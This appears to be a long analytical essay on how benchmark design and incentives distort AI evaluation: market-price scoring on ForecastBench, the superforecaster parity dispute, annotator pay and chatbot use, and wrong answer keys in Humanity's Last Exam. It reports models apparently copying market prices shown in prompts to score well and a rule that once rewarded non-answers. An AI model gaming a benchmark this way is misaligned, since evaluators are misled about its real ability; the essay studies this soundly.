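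Wolfers and Zitzewitz report that researchers entered prices from a real-money exchange and a play-money exchange in a forecasting contest for the 2003 American football season. The two sets of prices finished seventh and ninth among almost 2,000 entrants. Football attracts well-informed fans who enjoy being right, so the result may not carry over to questions that few people care about.

The sources of error also differ between platforms. A company can't insure itself against a tariff with Metaculus points, and Manski's argument about budgets doesn't apply when forecasters submit probabilities instead of trading. Manifold users do have limited budgets, so a long contract ties up currency they could use elsewhere. There is therefore no particular reason to expect a correction estimated on Kalshi to suit Manifold or Metaculus, even for the same question.

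### How large the errors are

Calibration studies average errors over groups of contracts, so errors in opposite directions can cancel out. Typical errors on single contracts may therefore be larger than the averages below. The studies also treat the exchange's recorded settlement as correct, though traders occasionally dispute it.

| Contracts | Average error in percentage points | Source |
|---|---|---|
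| Kalshi, about 5 cents, last ten days | 1.6 too high | Calculated from the fitted line of Bürgi and colleagues |
| Kalshi, about 50 cents, last ten days | Close to zero | Same |
| Kalshi, about 95 cents, last ten days | 1.5 too low | Same |
| Polymarket, below 10 cents | 0.2 too high or too low, depending on weighting | Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe |
| Polymarket, 90 cents or more | 0.3 to 0.8 too low | Same |
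| Kalshi, politics | 11.7 in either direction | Le |
| Kalshi, entertainment | 2.2 in either direction | Same |
| Kalshi, finance and weather | 1.6 in either direction | Same |
| Kalshi, sports and crypto | 0.8 and 0.7 in either direction | Same |
| Polymarket, temperature, 75 to 95 cents, six hours before the peak | About 10 too high | Qiu and Qiu |

Prices look good enough to compare forecasters who differ by several points on sports or crypto questions within about a week of settlement, and probably on most financial questions. Evaluators should be more careful with political prices, especially for contracts with months to run, and should at least check whether correcting the prices changes the result.

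Small price errors matter more for very cheap contracts, because good forecasts of unlikely events are so close together that a small error can reverse their ranking. An error of 1.6 points would rarely matter at 50 cents, but if a 5-cent contract has a true probability of 3.4%, the same error is nearly half that probability.

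## Whether using prices as the reference changes which models look best

ForecastBench has used market prices to score forecasts, to adjust scores for question difficulty and to inform forecasters. Scoring against a price can reverse a ranking, while adjusting for difficulty usually leaves it unchanged or improves it. Showing forecasters the price means a model can score well by repeating it.

### Scoring against the price or subtracting its score

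ForecastBench originally scored forecasts on unresolved market questions against the latest crowd forecast, and this could reward a model for not answering. Karger and colleagues explain that the benchmark replaced a missing market forecast with the crowd forecast from the due date, so that nobody would gain by scraping the market websites. If the crowd forecast then hardly changed, the missing answer received an almost perfect score.

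The rule may also have exaggerated the value of seeing the price. In the first results, from 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 0.107 on market questions with the price in its prompt and 0.133 without it. Seeing the price probably improved the forecasts, but the benchmark also scored forecasts on unresolved questions against a later price from the same market. The published averages mix resolved and unresolved questions, so they don't show how much of the difference came from each effect.

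Slides from ForecastBench (2025) show the rule still in force in April 2025, but it no longer seems to affect the main ranking. In *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous reanalysis of the benchmark's data, Dominus (2026) recalculated the market score for one group, the benchmark's *superforecasters* (people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts in earlier tournaments). The recalculation used only resolved questions and matched the published score to the first decimal place.

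The Forecasting Research Institute changed how it scores ForecastBench because forecasters who join at different times answer different questions. A forecaster who gets easy questions will have a better Brier score than an equally skilled one who gets hard questions. *How well can large language models predict the future?* (Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger) describes the new rule, which subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty. For a market question, that estimate is the market's Brier score.

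If f is the forecast, m the price and o the outcome, the adjusted score is (f − o)² − (m − o)². When all forecasters answer the same questions, the average of (m − o)² is the same for everyone. Subtracting it shifts every score by the same amount and can't change the ranking. Expanding the squares shows how this differs from scoring against the price:

(f − o)² − (m − o)² = (f − m)² − 2(f − m)(o − m).

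The first term on the right is the squared distance from the price, which is all the original rule counted before a question resolved. The second term gives credit for differing from the price in the direction of the outcome.

Suppose two contracts both trade at 60 cents, and only the first event happens. Three forecasters would score as follows, with lower numbers better in every column:

| Forecasts for the two events | Brier score | Brier score minus the market's | Squared distance from the price |
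|---|---|---|---|
| 80% and 40% | 0.10 | −0.16 | 0.04 |
| 50% and 50% | 0.25 | −0.01 | 0.01 |
| 60% and 60% (copies the price) | 0.26 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting the market's score from each forecaster's score leaves their ranking unchanged, but scoring them against the price reverses it completely. Vaticinus Research's *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026) proves the first point and finds identical rankings in all 25 ForecastBench rounds it covers. The preprint names no authors, but that matters little here because the proof is short enough for readers to check.

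When forecasters answer different questions, subtracting the market's score from theirs can change the ranking, and usually it should. According to Dominus, the superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.0830 on their 57 resolved market questions, while the market scored 0.1003. The benchmark's whole pool of questions was easier, and the market scored 0.0769 on it. Someone who copied the market on the whole pool would therefore have had a better raw score than the superforecasters, even though the superforecasters beat the market on the questions they answered. The adjusted scores put the superforecasters ahead, at −0.0173 against zero. In the Institute's simulations, which Dominus also reports, the adjusted ranking correlated at 0.91 with the forecasters' true ranking, compared with 0.64 for the ordinary Brier score.

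Errors in the price can still affect this comparison. If the price misses an event's true probability by b, the market's expected Brier score rises by b², so the question looks harder than it is. A forecaster whose questions had prices that were 10 percentage points off would receive an undeserved credit of 0.01 per question. This distortion is small compared with that from treating the price as the answer, but it could reorder forecasters whose scores differ by a few thousandths.

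Dominus also found that when the market's error on a question rises by 0.1, the average forecaster's error rises by only about 0.067, so subtracting the market's full error favours people who get hard questions. The superforecasters don't seem to have benefited, since reweighting the results for their mix of questions moved their adjusted score only from −0.0173 to −0.0179.

### Copying the shown price

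When the Institute opened the benchmark to outside submissions in autumn 2025, GPT-4.5 did best on market questions, even though several newer models had also taken part. Bastani and colleagues found that GPT-4.5's forecasts correlated at 0.994 with the prices it was shown. It submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions, and its forecasts differed from the price by a median of half a percentage point.

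The correlation alone wouldn't prove copying, since a careful forecaster who usually agrees with the market would also have a high one. Exact matches on a fifth of the questions are harder to explain that way. Bastani and colleagues point out that a model with internet access would have done better to look up the current price than to copy the one shown, which was typically ten days old by the due date.

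Showing models the price also obscured their progress. The best scores on market questions improved by 0.015 Brier points a year among models that received the price, and by 0.036 among models that received neither prices nor outside tools. A weak model that copies the price and a strong one that improves on it slightly will have similar scores, even if the strong model would do far better than the weak one when neither sees the price.

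ForecastBench now publishes its results on the *Brier Index*, which is a helpful scale for comparing models with a copier. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds define it in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* as (1 − √Brier score) × 100, so perfect foresight scores 100 and answering 50% to everything scores 50. They first called the index a strictly proper scoring rule, then corrected themselves. On a single question, it rewards exaggeration just as the absolute difference does, but over ten or more independent questions, honest forecasts are very nearly the best strategy. ForecastBench converts only the final average, so the ranking does not change.

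ForecastBench runs its own standard models twice on identical questions, with and without the shown price. Dominus compared 30 such runs:

| Forecasts on market questions | Brier Index |
|---|---|
| Always 50% | 50 |
| Standard models without the price (median) | 51.5 |
| Standard models with the price (median) | 68.1 |
| The shown price, unchanged (price-copying score) | 70.93 |

Without the price, these models did little better than someone who always answered 50%. Seeing the price improved their scores by about 16 points, but they still did worse than if they had simply submitted the price as their forecast. If an evaluator compared a model that had seen the price with one that hadn't, the difference in their scores would mostly reflect access to the price.

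Dominus also compared 527 entries, each with at least 50 resolved market questions, with the market price. Dominus repeatedly resampled each entry's questions to estimate how much its adjusted score might vary by chance. Among hundreds of tests, a few entries will seem to beat the price by luck, so Dominus applied a standard correction that limits the expected share of false discoveries to 5%. After this correction, 442 entries were significantly worse than the price and none was significantly better.

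The adjusted score uses the market price on the due date, which is ten days newer than the price in the prompt, so Dominus isn't quite right to describe the 442 as losing to the price they were shown. On 3,175 questions where both prices are known, the newer price was more accurate, with a Brier score of 0.0767 compared with 0.0843 for the shown price. A forecaster could therefore improve on the shown price and still be among the 442. A separate count does use the price-copying score, and 204 of the 273 leaderboard entries were at or below it, but this count includes no significance test. Many entries also date from 2024 or 2025, so neither figure is much evidence about the newest systems.

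Two entries beat the due-date price before the correction. The superforecasters' median forecast was ahead by 0.0173 (p = 0.017), and a system from Cassi AI by 0.0220 (p = 0.004). Dominus argues that these two need no correction, because others had singled them out weeks before the analysis. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark chose as its human comparison before any question had resolved. It is less convincing for Cassi, because the Institute had singled it out for its high score on much of the same data.

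Copying the due-date price would give an adjusted score of zero, so that alone can't explain Cassi's lead. The system might still have taken better prices from elsewhere. For example, some of the benchmark's questions come from Manifold, and a busier exchange may have a more accurate price for the same event.

Dominus recommends marking the price-copying score on the leaderboard, which would require no new data. Readers could then see which systems had improved on the price in their prompt. The mark would also help readers interpret the human result, because the superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written explanations mention the prices.

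### The dispute over parity with superforecasters

*The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, July 2026) reported that the founder of one forecasting company said its AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months. Sustained profits would be strong evidence that a system can beat market prices. But founders whose systems lost money have less reason to talk about them at conferences.

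Two weeks later, the Forecasting Research Institute announced in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The p-value for a difference from superforecasters was 0.41 for Cassi's system and between 0.14 and 0.16 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. Cassi's was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on market questions. By August, its Brier Index on those questions was 76.6, compared with 75.6 for the superforecasters.

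A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally good, because a small or noisy test often misses a real difference. The Institute was fairly careful about this, describing the results as more consistent with parity than with AI systems being better. It also noted that its superforecaster data came from 2024 and that the comparison grows less reliable with time.

Market prices affect only part of the claim, because half of the overall score comes from *dataset questions*, such as whether an inflation rate will rise. The benchmark scores these against official statistics and other published data. AI systems had matched the superforecasters on these questions by May 2026, and errors in market prices can't explain that result.

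The superforecasters made their forecasts in July 2024, and recent AI systems have answered only later questions. On market questions, the benchmark therefore compares how far each group beat the market price at the time. This comparison is fair only if prices were about equally hard to beat in both periods. Even a perfect forecaster can beat the price by only b² on average, where b is the price's error. If prices are typically off by 15 percentage points, the largest possible lead is 0.0225, and if they are off by 17 points, it is 0.0289. That difference of 0.0064 is larger than the 0.0047 gap between Cassi and the superforecasters, so a modest change in the accuracy of prices could change which of them ranks first.

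Good Judgment's *Not So Fast*, published eight days after the Institute's announcement, objected that the AI systems had kept improving while the human forecasts still dated from 2024. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions to governments, companies and charities, so it would lose business if clients believed software was as good. But readers can check most of its objections against published information.

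The complaint about old forecasts is sound, and the Institute had already listed the problem as a caveat. Good Judgment is also right that some market questions look much like dataset questions. One asked whether Messi would score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup, which tests little judgment about geopolitics. But Good Judgment overstates its case when it describes the superforecasters as working largely alone. Karger and colleagues report that, about halfway through the nine-day exercise, participants could see each other's forecasts and reasoning and discuss every question. Each question received about eight forecasts on average, whereas Good Judgment says that even its most basic client projects use at least 16 people.

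Good Judgment also criticised the Institute for saying nothing more about copying. The July announcement did not mention the near-perfect correlation between GPT-4.5's forecasts and the prices it was shown, or examine whether the leading systems were doing something similar. Dominus's reanalysis a month later partly answers that second question.

The published scores can mislead even when no forecast changes. In April 2026, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the superforecasters 80.3 on market questions and the best AI system 75.8, and described the AI's error as about 50% larger. By August, the superforecasters' score had fallen to 75.6, although their forecasts and their lead over the market had not changed. To produce the published scores, the benchmark adds the market's average Brier score back to each adjusted score, and that average had risen by more than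 a third as harder questions resolved. With the August average, the same gap in adjusted scores would have made the AI's error only 33% larger than the superforecasters'. Comparing adjusted scores avoids this problem.

Outside ForecastBench, Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on Federal Reserve interest-rate decisions since November 2024. By Good Judgment's account, the AI did about as well as the market, and in its written reasoning before one meeting it reported relying heavily on market-based trackers. The superforecasters did better than the market. Before the September 2025 cut, for example, they put the chance of a cut at 100%, while the market stayed in the low 90s.

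The AI's explanation is better evidence that it relies on prices than a correlation would be, though models don't always describe their reasoning accurately. There is less evidence that superforecasters beat the market. The Federal Reserve holds eight scheduled meetings a year, so the test can include little more than a dozen decisions. In September 2025, raising a forecast from 92% to 100% would have improved the Brier score by only 0.0064, but a forecast of 100% would have received the worst possible score if the Federal Reserve had left rates unchanged.

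The Institute has scheduled a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. If current AI systems answer the same questions, the market's score will cancel out of the comparison, so it won't depend on the assumption that prices were equally accurate in 2024 and 2026.

### Contests scored on outcomes

Metaculus runs contests that compare AI systems with people without using a market price. In the summer 2026 Metaculus Cup, people and bots competed on the same leaderboard. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) shows a bot in first place on August 20, with 661 points to the best human's 621, and bots in five of the top ten places. De Neufville, who works with an AI forecasting company, had written a year earlier that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. When the contest ended in September, AI systems took the top two places (AFP, *Start-ups are betting on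 AI to predict the future*, October 2026), and an AI won the Cup for the first time.

Metaculus also compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. In its early bot contests, it collected both sides' forecasts before revealing the community's forecast, so neither side could copy it. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that the professionals won the latest round by 0.26 points per question, which is effectively a tie (p = 0.935). They had led by 20.03 points in the second quarter of 2025 and by 1.25 in spring 2026. Good Judgment had cited these contests in July as evidence that professionals lead by a large margin, but that lead has nearly disappeared.

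The result also depends on which bots are compared. A team of all 274 bots lost to the professionals by 12.08 points per question. Individually, four of the ten professionals finished above every bot, even though the two teams were almost level.

These results make it unlikely that ForecastBench's finding of near-parity comes mainly from its use of prices. Contests scored on outcomes, which used different questions and a different scoring method, also show the best AI systems and skilled people about level. These contests are too small to show whether Cassi's system is better than the superforecasters, because luck could easily produce a gap as small as the one on ForecastBench.

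### Measuring what a forecaster adds to the price

A trader who can already see the price wants to know whether a model would improve on it. Neither an ordinary Brier score nor a comparison with a weaker baseline shows this directly. In *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, for example, four Claude models scored 0.024 to 0.033 better than a constant forecast equal to the share of events that happened. The study didn't include market prices, so the models might have known much less than the traders did.

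*LLM-as-a-Prophet* (Yang, Mahns and colleagues, 2025) presents Prophet Arena, a benchmark that gives every model the same news and current market prices. It scores forecasts against outcomes and includes the market price as a competing forecast. It also calculates the return from betting on each model's forecasts. A model that copies the price can't earn a profit on this measure because its forecasts give no reason to bet. In the first results, which covered 1,367 events, some models had promising returns, but models absorbed new information more slowly than markets did as events approached.

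Models can rank differently by profit than by accuracy. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 60 cents, and two models put the chance at 61% and 95%. With a fixed stake, both would buy Yes and earn the same return, but if the event doesn't happen, their Brier scores are 0.37 and 0.90. Returns also depend heavily on a few cheap contracts, since one bought at 5 cents earns 19 times the stake if it pays out.

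Another approach is to mix a model's forecasts with the price and see whether the mixture beats the price alone. Let D be the average of (f − m)², which measures how far the model departs from the price. Let C be the average of (f − m)(o − m), which is positive if the departures tend to be in the right direction. A mixture that gives the model a weight of w has a Brier score that differs from the market's by

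w²D − 2wC.

The best weight on the model is C/D, and the resulting mixture improves on the price by C²/D. The model beats the price on its own (w = 1) only if C is more than half of D. If C is positive but smaller than that, the model is less accurate than the price, but mixing the two can still improve on the price. With D = 0.04 and C = 0.01, for example, the model's Brier score is 0.02 worse than the market's, but a mixture that gives the model a weight of one quarter scores 0.0025 better than the market. A model that copies the price would rank above this one on the Brier score, even though it adds nothing to the price. The evaluator has to choose the weight using other questions, because otherwise even a useless model would seem to help by chance.

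Current models have not done well on this test. In *ForecastGym*, Tao, Li and Fan (2026) gave five models search results about 144 questions from Polymarket and Kalshi and removed any result that revealed the market price. The market's Brier score was 0.176, better than the models' scores of 0.208 to 0.244. Even a mixture of model forecast and price, weighted toward the price, did worse than the price alone. When Gemini 3.8 Flash could see the price, it kept about half of its disagreement with the market. Its score improved by 0.018 but was still 0.010 worse than the market's, so it would have scored better by copying the price.

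The models in this test were fairly simple agents that read a fixed set of search results, and a system built for forecasting, such as Cassi's, might do better. The prices were also harder to copy well than many of ForecastBench's, because Tao and colleagues excluded contracts priced below 10% or above 90%, whereas about half of ForecastBench's market questions are priced within 5 points of 0 or 100%. On standard sports contracts, the models came within 0.004 of the market. Most of the gap came from other subjects, such as album sales and review scores, often because the search had missed information that was already public.

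The market could have an unfair advantage if traders have newer information than the models. To address this, Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, compared language models that had no internet access to the market price at the time each model's training data ended. The models were still substantially less accurate. The questions came from Manifold, so the market was more accurate even though traders had no real money at stake.

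Vaticinus Research tried to measure how much information forecasters add to the market price on ForecastBench. It first predicted outcomes from the price alone, then added a forecaster's probabilities and measured how much the predictions improved. Standard models improved the predictions by about 0.001 nats per question, which means the probability given to what happened rose by about 0.1% of its previous value. This improvement did not increase between 2024 and 2026. Superforecasters improved the predictions by about 0.09 nats, or roughly 9%.

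The contrast is striking but needs independent confirmation. The authors are anonymous and develop their own forecasting systems. The human figure comes from a single round with 23 superforecasters and 56 market questions. The main figure for models excludes systems that companies submitted with their own search and research tools. Vaticinus Research found that those systems added somewhat more, but considered the evidence fragile.

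The measure is also too noisy to rank individual models. When Vaticinus Research randomly split the questions in half, the rankings from the two halves had a correlation of only 0.09, compared with 0.87 for the Brier score. An evaluator could use the measure to test whether models as a group add anything to the price, but would need far more questions to tell which model adds the most.

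## What annotators are paid to do, and how it shows in the labels

Unlike traders on a prediction market, who lose money when they are wrong, annotators usually lose nothing unless the client notices the mistake. Their pay therefore depends on what the client can see: how many items they finish, whether their work looks acceptable and whether their answers match other people's.

### Pay per item, approval and agreement

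Flat pay per item rewards haste, and making part of the pay depend on agreement with other annotators may not prevent this. On the news-matching dataset CrossNews-UA, $0.11 of the $0.26 for each pair of articles depended on agreeing with the majority. If an annotator took the average nine minutes per pair and agreed with the majority 95% of the time, they would earn $1.70 an hour. If they rushed, taking half as long, and their agreement fell to 80%, they would lose less than two cents a pair but earn $3.17 an hour, provided their written comments still satisfied the client.

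Mason and Watts (2009) paid workers on Mechanical Turk different rates to put sets of traffic-camera images in chronological order. The better-paid workers completed more sets but sorted them no more accurately. They also thought their work was worth more, so at every rate people tended to feel underpaid. *Economics of Sourcing Human Data* (Santy, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) cites this experiment among the studies behind a common belief that higher pay produces more effort and better work, but the experiment supports only the part about effort.

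A bonus for quality can produce better work. Ho and co-authors (2015) had Mechanical Turk workers proofread text and paid some of them extra for finding enough of the errors. The bonus improved the work, but Ho and co-authors concluded that such bonuses help only where extra effort produces better answers. A bonus would not, for example, help an annotator who doesn't know how to tell a melanoma from a mole.

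Approval ratings give annotators a reason to submit what the client expects. Clients commonly require an approval rate above 95%, which newcomers can lose most easily. A worker with 96 approvals from 100 tasks falls below the threshold after two more rejections, while one with 960 approvals from 1,000 tasks stays above it after ten. Newcomers therefore have good reason to avoid unusual answers that a client might mistake for carelessness.

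Researchers know more about how well ratings filter workers than about how they affect honesty. Peer, Vosgerau and Acquisti (2014) found that Mechanical Turk workers with approval rates above 95% rarely failed attention checks, while those below 90% often did. But an attention check has one obvious answer, so it can catch people who don't read the question but can't show whether careful readers hide an opinion that the client might reject.

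Bonuses for agreement lead people to guess the majority's answer, which sometimes improves accuracy. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested 14 social and financial incentives on about 2,000 Mechanical Turk workers, who answered factual questions about a website. Most incentives had weak effects. Accuracy improved most when workers had to think about how others would answer and their pay depended on it. The questions had correct answers that a careful reader could find, so thinking about how other careful readers would answer helped workers find them.

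The method works less well for rare labels. Suppose 90% of news pairs don't match. An annotator who always answers "no match" will agree with an accurate colleague on 90% of pairs and collect nearly every agreement bonus, while missing every match. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, reviews measures that correct for this. The best known is Cohen's kappa,

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ),

where Pₒ is the share of items on which two annotators agree and Pₑ is the share expected by chance. In this example, both are 0.9, so kappa is zero.

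Kappa also rises when annotators make the same guess about what the client wants. James treats agreement as an indicator of reliability, not an absolute measure of quality.

### What volunteers do differently

Unpaid contributors have no financial reason to rush. Santy and colleagues point to Wikipedia and Reddit, where people produce valuable data because they enjoy the activity or want recognition. They argue that payment can weaken such motives, and describe a 1973 experiment with preschool children who already liked drawing. Afterwards, children who had been promised a reward spent less time drawing by choice than those who had received no reward or an unexpected one. Judges also rated their drawings slightly lower.

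The experiment is less relevant to repetitive work, such as labelling hundreds of pairs of news stories, which annotators probably never did for pleasure. Comparisons between volunteers and paid workers are also hard to interpret. Munir and colleagues attribute volunteers' greater accuracy on specialised material to their motivation, but people who volunteer to label a subject also tend to know more about it. A fair test would take people with the same knowledge and pay only half of them.

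Unpaid work has its own bias, because it attracts people who find the task interesting. That may matter little for identifying birds, but people who volunteer to judge whether a joke is offensive may differ from everyone else in what they find offensive, which is what the client wants to measure.

### Annotators who use language models

Flat pay and approval ratings both reward annotators who paste items into a chatbot, because they can finish each item in seconds and submit a fluent answer that the client is likely to approve.

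In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West made the first measurement of how many crowd workers use language models. They asked 44 Mechanical Turk workers to summarise medical abstracts, looked for signs of model use in their keystrokes and text, and estimated that 33% to 46% had used one. In a larger follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky and co-authors put the share at about 30% when the instructions didn't mention language models. Asking people not to use them and making it harder to copy text cut the share by about half. Model use made the summaries more alike, but summaries from people asked not to use models left out more of the important information.

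Zhang, Xu and Alvero (2025) asked Prolific participants whether they had used language models to answer open-ended survey questions, and 34% said they had. The true share may be higher, since people don't always admit to it.

All three studies concern writing, which leaves evidence that a click on "toxic" or "not toxic" doesn't. It would be a mistake to assume that a third of click labels come from models. A chatbot saves less time when the task is only a click, although it would still be tempting for a long article or a complicated set of categories.

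If annotators use models to produce their labels, comparing a model with "human" labels becomes partly circular. Suppose a model agrees with real human labels on 70% of items and with another model's labels on 90%. If 30% of the "human" labels come from that other model, measured agreement rises to 76% without any change in the model being tested.

*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) measured a closely related effect with 410 annotators from Prolific. They worked mainly on 200 quotations from group conversations in New York about health and COVID vaccines, deciding which of 20 themes applied to each. A theme counted if at least three of five people chose it. One group worked without suggestions, while others saw suggestions from GPT-4, either as text or already highlighted on the screen, and could accept or change them. Because the researchers supplied the suggestions,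 the study shows how much people follow a model but not how many consult one secretly.

Annotators who saw GPT-4's suggested themes followed them closely. Only 40% of the suggestions matched the majority choice of people who worked alone, compared with 81% to 87% for people who had seen them. Telling annotators that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators still seemed to be reading, because they failed the comprehension checks about as often with suggestions as without. They weren't faster with suggestions, though they also had to answer an extra question about each set.

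Schroeder and colleagues then scored GPT-4 against both sets of labels using F1, which combines the share of a model's labels that are correct with the share of correct labels it finds. GPT-4's average F1 was 0.47 against labels from people who had worked alone and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. The score for Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when annotators saw its own suggestions.

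Annotators' use of one model can raise another model's score. When Schroeder and colleagues treated GPT-4's labels as the reference, Llama scored 0.62, compared with 0.44 against human labels. An evaluator therefore can't avoid circularity just by testing a model the annotators probably didn't use.

The suggestions also changed what the data appeared to show about the community. People working alone found "basing decisions on data" as a reason for vaccination in four quotations, but they found it in 19 with GPT-4's suggestions. The lower number may not be right, because the themes are subjective, annotators working alone often disagreed, and a model may detect things that tired people miss. But labels that GPT-4 influenced can't be used to test whether it interprets these conversations as people do.

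Clients increasingly hire annotators to check a model's labels rather than write their own, according to Munir and colleagues, who cite evidence that checkers tend to confirm plausible suggestions. Disagreeing takes more thought, and annotators on flat pay earn nothing extra for it. When a dataset has millions of items, people can check only a sample.

### Humanity's Last Exam

Experts respond to incentives too. By 2024, leading models scored above 90% on several popular tests, so the nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI set out to build a harder one. The two organisations and the HLE Contributors Consortium (2026) describe the resulting test, Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities*. The exam contains 2,500 public questions from nearly 1,000 contributors, mostly academics and people with graduate degrees.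 About 41% of the questions are mathematics, and the rest range from chemistry to the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew.

The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes, with $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone with an accepted question could also become a co-author of the paper. Each question was first tested on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. To qualify, a question with a short written answer had to be answered incorrectly by all of them, while a multiple-choice question could be answered correctly by one, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human review.

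Reviewers with graduate degrees then helped to refine the questions, and organisers and experts approved the final set. According to the earlier preprint, *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), reviewers did not have to fully check a contributor's reasoning if that would take "more than 5 minutes". This was understandable for questions so specialised that few people could answer them, but it left the contributor mainly responsible for ensuring that the answer was right.

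A question with a wrong answer key could therefore earn a contributor as much as a hard one. Some incentives discouraged this, because the organisers chose prize-winners for quality and published contributors' names. But the only condition every question had to meet was that the models failed it, and that was also the easiest condition for a mistaken question to meet.

In 2025 FutureHouse, which builds AI systems for searching scientific literature, noticed odd answers while testing its own system on Humanity's Last Exam. It used AI tools and human experts to check the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that about 29% of the answers (95% confidence interval ±3.7 percentage points) were incorrect or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse blamed the errors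 on the incentive to write questions that defeat models, which it thought had encouraged trick questions. It released a smaller set of questions that it had checked.

One question asked which noble gas made up the smallest share of Earth's matter in 2002. The official answer was oganesson, of which scientists have made only a few atoms. FutureHouse objected that oganesson is probably a solid under ordinary conditions, that some chemists doubt it behaves like a noble gas, and that published surveys of Earth's noble gases leave it out. A model that gave the answer found in those surveys would have been marked wrong.

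The organisers reviewed biology, chemistry and health questions themselves and found that experts disputed about 18% of the answers. The figure rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's, if one dissenting expert was enough to count against an answer. In several cases, one reviewer knew of an old paper or a basic concept that others had missed, which resolved the dispute in the contributor's favour. The organisers therefore argued for using several reviewers and giving the contributor a chance to reply. They estimated a disagreement rate of 15.4% for the whole public exam, after an audit in which students from leading US universities tried to solve a sample of 200 questions in full.

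Most of the gap between 18% and 29% could thus come from the rule for counting a dispute, and the organisers' rule seems better for questions this obscure. They also say that some answers draw on contributors' own experiments and are hard to confirm from the literature. That may be true, but it is a weaker defence, because in the same paper they promise solutions that are "unambiguous and easily verifiable", and an evaluator can't tell whether an unpublished result is correct.

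### Why the filter collects wrong answers

Even if no contributor had tried to exploit the prizes, the filter would have raised the share of wrong answer keys. Suppose a share e of submitted questions have a wrong key, and models answer a share c of the sound questions correctly. Assume also that models never give the same wrong answer as the key. Every question with a wrong key then survives, along with a share 1 − c of the sound ones. Among the survivors, the share with a wrong key is

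e / (e + (1 − e)(1 − c)).

If 4% of submitted questions have wrong answer keys and filtering removes the 80% of sound questions that models solve, 17% of the remaining questions have wrong keys. If models solve 95% of the sound questions, the share rises to 45%. The test therefore gets worse as the filtering models improve, even if contributors are just as careful.

HLE's numbers fit this explanation. About 19% of attempts got past the models, so an error rate of 3% among all attempts could have become 16% among those that passed. The calculation is rough, since contributors often revised a question and tried again, and reviewers later discarded most of the 13,000 candidates. But it shows that a high error rate can arise without careless or dishonest contributors.

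The filter also removes some questions whose answer keys are wrong. If a contributor and a model share a misconception, the model's answer matches the key and the filter rejects the question. HLE's remaining errors are therefore mostly ones that the filtering models did not share, and they lower the scores of capable models. Labels written with a model's help raise those scores instead.

### What happened when others corrected the exam

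After release, Scale AI offered financial rewards to people who found and reported major errors. The organisers checked each report, sometimes with the original contributor. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a regularly updated version.

In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at the Chinese company Alibaba reviewed all 2,500 HLE questions. They used outside experts and repeated attempts by several AI models, and Alibaba's own experts made the final decision. They approved 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and marked 689 as uncertain. Some revisions changed only the explanation, which doesn't affect scores, so the 46% of questions revised is not the share with wrong answers.

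Most of the answers that Zhai and colleagues changed had been wrong, not just badly formatted. One question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a large model accepts or rejects it. Annotators had to say how often the large model would accept the draft if the same model did both jobs. The correct answer in theory is exactly 100%, but the original answer was less than 100%, on the grounds that there are small numerical differences between computer chips' operations.

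The team tested models on the text-only questions before and after the corrections:

| Model | All questions, original | All questions, corrected | Changed questions, original | Changed questions, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4% | 48.2% | 19.0% | 48.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0% | 46.8% | 20.0% | 50.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4% | 43.3% | 14.4% | 52.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0% | 38.8% | 14.2% | 48.2% |
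| Qwen3-Max | 30.0% | 38.2% | 14.2% | 48.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9% | 36.4% | 7.9% | 47.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 19.9% | 29.0% | 8.3% | 43.1% |

The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed. For most models, the overall gain is about 26% of the gain on these questions, which implies that roughly a quarter of the exam's questions needed a correction that could affect scores.

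The corrections raised every model's score but kept the models in the same overall order, except that two previously tied models were separated. Someone who used the exam only to find the best model would have chosen the same one. But the gaps between models changed, and DeepSeek V3.2 went from about five points behind Claude Opus 4.5 to about two. On the changed questions alone, GPT-5.2 moved from third place to first.

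GPT-5.2 got 52% of the changed questions right after correction, while its scores imply that it got only about 40% of the others right. The filter could explain this, because an easy question with a wrong key would have passed as hard, then become easy again once the key was fixed. But Zhai and colleagues also used models to find and repair errors, so some corrected keys may be biased towards answers that models tend to give. Human experts made the final decisions, which reduces this risk but doesn't remove it. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, although Qwen3-Max gained no more than its competitors.

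The wrong answer keys also affected the organisers' finding that models were often confident and wrong. The exam asks models how confident they are, and on the changed questions GPT-5.2's calibration error fell from 63 to 28 after the corrections, because many of its confident answers had been right. Across the whole exam, the error fell only from 45 to 36, so most of the overconfidence remained.

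### Votes on Arena

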